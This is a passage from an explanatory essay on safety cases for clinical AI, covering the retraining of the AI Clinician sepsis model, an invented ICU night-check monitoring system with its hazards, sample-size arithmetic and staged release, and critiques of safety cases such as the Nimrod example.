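| D. Maximum fluid | Mean arterial pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

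The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each decision in the records that matched a scenario. Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians made an unsafe choice at 21,489 (2.18%), the original model at 20,079 (2.04%) and the retrained model at 18,929 (1.92%). The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, or about 26 fewer per 10,000 data points.

These reductions are approximate because the clinicians' choices in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Scenario C overlaps with A, but the overlap can account for at most 356 of the difference.

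#### How far the evidence reaches

The figures support only the claim that, on stored records, the retrained model recommended these four choices less often than clinicians made them. Several challenges undercut the inference from this result to the conclusion that the model is safer than clinicians.

The team used the same four scenarios to decide which choices to penalise and which to count when scoring the model, so an improvement was likely whether or not the model had become safer in other ways. The counts also come from the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for verification on data that developers have not seen.

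Given this advantage, retraining helped surprisingly little. The model made 1,150 fewer unsafe choices, a drop of 6%. A fixed rule outside the model could block every unsafe choice, although someone would have to decide which dose to give instead. Imrie and colleagues describe this approach, in which a separate safeguard replaces a dangerous action with one already known to be safe. It seems a better way to enforce a strict limit than a penalty that the model can trade against other rewards.

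The score also can't reveal hazards outside the four scenarios. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor dose. Electronic records also don't capture all the fluid a patient loses, and the software might recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. After retraining, the model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. This change in treatment may correct untreated low blood pressure, but it needs its own safety check.

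The data were retrospective, so the model's recommendations did not guide anyone's treatment. Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the model's decisions at 99.5 before retraining and 90 after, compared with 0 for the clinicians' decisions. These values are in units of the model's own reward, not lives saved. The team did not assess whether patients did better after decisions labelled safe than after those labelled unsafe.

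Some clinicians probably had good reasons that don't appear in the records. The team tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but expects some dying patients remained. Doctors may also deliberately raise blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, which suggests they sometimes tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well.

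The retrained model's apparent advantage over clinicians is 2,560 choices. It would disappear if clinicians had good reasons for that many of their own choices, about 12%, when the model recommended something else.

Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they left data management and field testing out of their study. Their main contribution is to turn a vague question about safety into four statements that others can test and dispute. In a silent trial, researchers could repeat the count on new patients and ask clinicians for their reasons at the time.

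### A hypothetical system for spacing out night checks

The following example is invented. In a 20-bed ICU, nurses examine every patient hourly at night, which often wakes people who are recovering well. A new system combines the bedside monitor's data with data from a chest patch that measures breathing and movement. When a patient seems stable, the system notifies the nurse that the next check can wait up to three hours. The nurse may still check sooner, and all bedside alarms stay on.

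The hospital restricts the system to adults who have been stable for 12 hours. It excludes anyone who is delirious, has a brain injury, is on a ventilator or is receiving vasopressors. At most 12 patients can have spaced checks at once.

A miss occurs when a patient deteriorates and nobody notices by the time an hourly check would have found the problem. This definition compares the system with existing care rather than perfect care. The claim is that the system misses no more than 1% of deteriorations between 11 pm and 6 am on this unit. The 1% limit is a clinical judgement that the hospital has to defend to its staff and patients.

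| Hazard | Requirement | Evidence needed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached sensor gives a believable reading | Detect loss of contact within one minute | Tests with sensors loosened on purpose, on still and restless patients | Mark the reading as invalid; return to hourly checks |
| Larger errors in a subgroup, such as high oxygen readings in darker skin | Meet the 1% limit in each group | Arterial blood samples, measured skin tone and enough deteriorations in each group | Keep hourly checks for any group without this evidence |
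| Lost network | Warn staff within 30 seconds; bedside alarms keep working | Tests that cut the network and power and install updates during simulated monitoring | Bedside alarms and hourly checks |
| Ignored alert | A nurse reaches the bedside within five minutes for 95% of urgent alerts | Night-time drills and records of arrival, not of button presses | Call a second nurse, then the doctor on duty |
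| Changed patient mix | Use the system only for the kinds of patients in the tests | Monthly comparison of admissions, event rates and sensor data with the test data | Keep hourly checks for the new group until the team has tested it |
| Too few staff to respond | Allow spaced checks only when enough nurses are free to respond | Staffing records and drills with several alerts at once | Call in staff and start no new spaced checks |

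Most of these fallbacks need nurses. With 12 patients on three-hourly checks, nurses make four checks an hour. If the network fails, they have to make 12. At ten minutes each, the eight extra checks take 80 minutes of nursing time an hour, more than one nurse can provide. So the hospital can't use the time saved on ordinary nights to reduce its night staff unless it also lowers the limit of 12 patients.

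A staff shortage is even harder to handle, because returning to hourly checks would add work when the unit is least able to do it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue that when a system needs more supervision than staff can give, the hospital should strengthen supervision or reduce what the system may do, rather than suppress warnings to make the workload fit. For the night-check system, that means reducing the number of patients it covers before the shift begins, while someone is still free to examine them.

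Fallbacks can also fail together. If the alerts to the first and second nurse travel over the same network, escalation helps when the first nurse is busy but not when the network fails. Testing each row of the table separately would not reveal this shared dependence.

### How much data the miss rate needs

If the system misses a share *p* of deteriorations, the probability that it misses none in *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

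*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for samples of more than 30. Under this rule, a hospital needs 300 deteriorations with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If the system misses any, the hospital needs more.

| Misses found | Deteriorations needed | Time at four a day | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 75 days | 25 years |
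| 1 | About 475 | About 4 months | About 40 years |
| 2 | About 630 | About 5 months | About 53 years |

Four deteriorations a day might be realistic for a whole ICU, but the night-check system covers only stable patients for seven hours a night, so one a month may be closer. To save time, the hospital could count deteriorations among sicker patients, but those may be easier to detect. It could also pool a year of data from 25 similar units. That would assume the miss rate is the same in all of them, and prediction models often perform worse in a new hospital.

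*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule applies to each subgroup separately. If a tenth of deteriorations occur in patients with dark skin, recording 300 in that group requires about 3,000 in total, which takes just over two years even at four a day. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the number needed in each group from 300 to about 460, according to the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.

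These calculations assume that the hospital finds every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The hourly checks are the best way to find misses, so the hospital should collect its 300 events while those checks continue. Once nurses visit every three hours, a patient could get worse and recover between visits without anyone knowing, and the system would appear to miss fewer events than it does.

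The events must also be independent. Repeated drops in one patient's oxygen level are not independent, especially if a badly placed sensor affects all of them.

Testing the whole sequence would be more useful than testing each part separately. If the sensor, software, network and nurse each fail independently in 1% of deteriorations, the system fails in nearly 4%. To keep the total to 1%, each part would have to fail in no more than about 0.25%, and demonstrating that rate for a single part would take 1,200 events.

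With no misses in 300 events, the 1% upper bound is not an estimate of the true miss rate, which may be far lower. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device used partly in ICU patients, reports its results this way and states that observing no events does not establish a rate of zero.

The number of missed deteriorations that a 1% limit allows depends on how often patients in the unit deteriorate. At that rate, a unit with four deteriorations a day would miss one every 25 days, while a unit with one a month would miss one about every eight years. The hospital should therefore state the limit both as a share of deteriorations and as the number of patients it expects to be affected each year.

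### From informing to acting

The same sensors and software need more evidence as they take over more of the nurse's decision. Each degree of autonomy in the table needs its own evidence as well as the evidence listed above it.

| Degree | What the night-check system does | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows trends in breathing and movement | Accuracy in the patients it will monitor; tests of whether nurses read the display correctly |
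| Alert | Calls a nurse when the patient may be deteriorating | Miss rate, alerts per bed per night and time until a nurse arrives |
| Recommend | Tells the nurse that the next check can wait | How often nurses follow wrong advice; a trial comparing spaced checks with hourly ones |
| Act | Removes the check from the nurse's task list | Miss rate without the nurse's judgement; tests with deliberate faults; evidence that nurses can take over in time |

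A human check can reduce the evidence needed for the software, but only if the check catches errors. Suppose nurses overruled 83% of wrong recommendations, the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped in the Imperial simulation. The software could then be wrong in 5.9% of deteriorations, and the whole system would still miss only 1%. By the rule of three, showing that the software's error rate is below 5.9% takes about 51 events with no errors, while a system that acts alone would need 300 to show a rate below 1%.

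The safety case for the night-check system probably can't include that reduction. The doctors in the simulation had the patient in front of them and were looking at extreme errors. A nurse deciding whether to postpone a visit may have only the same readings that misled the software.

Habli and colleagues describe a related dilemma for systems that only give advice. If clinicians work out their own answer every time, the software adds little, but if they accept its answer without checking, they are no longer a safeguard. Either way, the safety case has to cover the clinician and the software together.

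Better software may not improve decisions, even when people remain in charge. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish trial of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrest better than the human operators did, but operators who had its help did not improve significantly, which a study of the software's accuracy alone would not have shown. Too many false alarms may have reduced operators' confidence in it, or the operators may already have been too good to improve much.

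The degrees of autonomy are also less distinct in use than in the table. A busy nurse who sees a steady trend on the screen may postpone a check even if the system never recommends doing so. The hospital should watch for this when the system is only supposed to inform, because nurses may start spacing out their checks before anyone has shown that longer gaps are safe.

### A staged release with stopping rules

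The hospital can introduce the system in stages, so that patients depend on it only after it has passed the test for the previous stage. The conditions below belong to the same invented example.

| Stage | What happens at night | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent | Nurses check hourly and can't see the output | 300 deteriorations with no misses, pooled across hospitals if necessary |
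| 2. Inform and alert | Nurses check hourly and can see the output | Nurses reach 95% of urgent alerts within five minutes |
| 3. Recommend to a few | Checks every two hours for up to four patients | Three months without reaching a stopping rule |
| 4. Recommend to more | Checks every three hours for up to 12 patients, in randomly chosen months | Trial results that rule out an unacceptable increase in harm |
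| 5. Act | The software reschedules checks itself | A new safety case |

The hospital should write its stopping rules before the first stage, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. It would stop spaced checks immediately if a late check may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It would also stop them if the same unexplained fault affected two patients, or if there were two misses in a block of 100 deteriorations.

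That last rule would nearly always stop a system with a true miss rate of 5%, because a block of 100 would have a 96% chance of containing at least two misses. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be less than 0.5%. At exactly 1%, it would be 26%, so the rule would sometimes stop a system that just meets its limit. A hospital may well prefer that to letting a dangerous system continue.

At one deterioration a month, a unit would take more than eight years to record a block of 100. The hospital therefore also needs stopping rules based on things that happen every night. It could stop autonomous monitoring if nurses arrived late for more than 5% of urgent alerts in a month, or if more than a tenth of the monitoring time produced no valid signal. Either result would mean that the assumptions in the safety case no longer held on the unit, though not necessarily that patients were being harmed.

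Liu and Liu propose similar rules for AI agents that manage patients over long periods. If a warning sign persists, the hospital should restrict or suspend the system without waiting for proof of the cause. The software should not be able to change its own limits or restart automatically when the figures improve. A person has to authorise the restart and specify what the system may do and for how long. These precautions are sensible, but the framework is conceptual and nobody has yet tested whether it improves safety.

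A new version of the software or sensor should go back to the silent stage. The 300 earlier events count towards the new version only if the hospital can explain why the change doesn't affect detection. The hospital might be able to do this for a faster display, but not for a retrained model.

The system may also change the conditions in which it works. Habli and colleagues argue that a static safety case can't cope with adaptive AI, because the AI's behaviour typically alters the clinical environment and so invalidates the case's assumptions. Even a fixed model can affect its own inputs. If it relies on nurses' notes, as CONCERN does, nurses who visit less often may write fewer of them. The hospital should compare the notes from stages 1 and 3 before it moves to stage 4.

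### Objections and replies

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In the speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) traced the deeper causes to organisation and management. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review Haddon-Cave called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" because it was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

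The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. AMLAS could easily encourage this, because a hospital could file all the evidence it calls for without changing the system or the ward. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, reports that the full AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

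The usual reply is that the Nimrod documents were a bad safety case, not a fair example of one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case should start with the design, continue until the system goes out of use, and rest on risk management. This describes good practice convincingly, but it doesn't help a hospital recognise bad practice in its own files. A hospital could check by listing what its safety case has changed, and if the list is empty, the safety case is probably just paperwork. In the night-check example, the safety case prevented a cut in night staffing and kept some groups of patients on hourly checks.

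Another objection, raised by Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, is confirmation bias. A team that starts by claiming its system is safe will look for evidence that supports the claim. To counter this, Hawkins would have developers look for challenges at each level of the argument before adding the next, and then submit the case for independent review.

That should help, but developers who write their own challenges may choose ones they can answer. In the AI Clinician study, the same team defined the hazards, set the penalty and calculated the score. The reviewers of the night-check system should have the raw data and enough time to build the best case against it. The hospital should also decide beforehand which results would make it abandon the claim that the system is safe enough.

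There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method themselves, concede this in *Safety Cases*. They add that money spent on safety cases may be taken from other safety work, and might be better spent on detailed technical standards. Evidence is similarly scarce for most safety activities, because serious accidents are rare and organisations differ in many ways.

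A hospital also can't decide whether a safety case is sound by calculating how confident it should be in the whole argument. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. The 3/*n* bound applies to one measured rate and can't account for a hazard that nobody thought of.

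Researchers could test safety cases directly in a small experiment. They would give several hospital teams the same monitoring system with the same hidden faults, then ask half the teams to write a safety case and half to follow a technical standard. They would compare how many faults each group found in the same number of hours.
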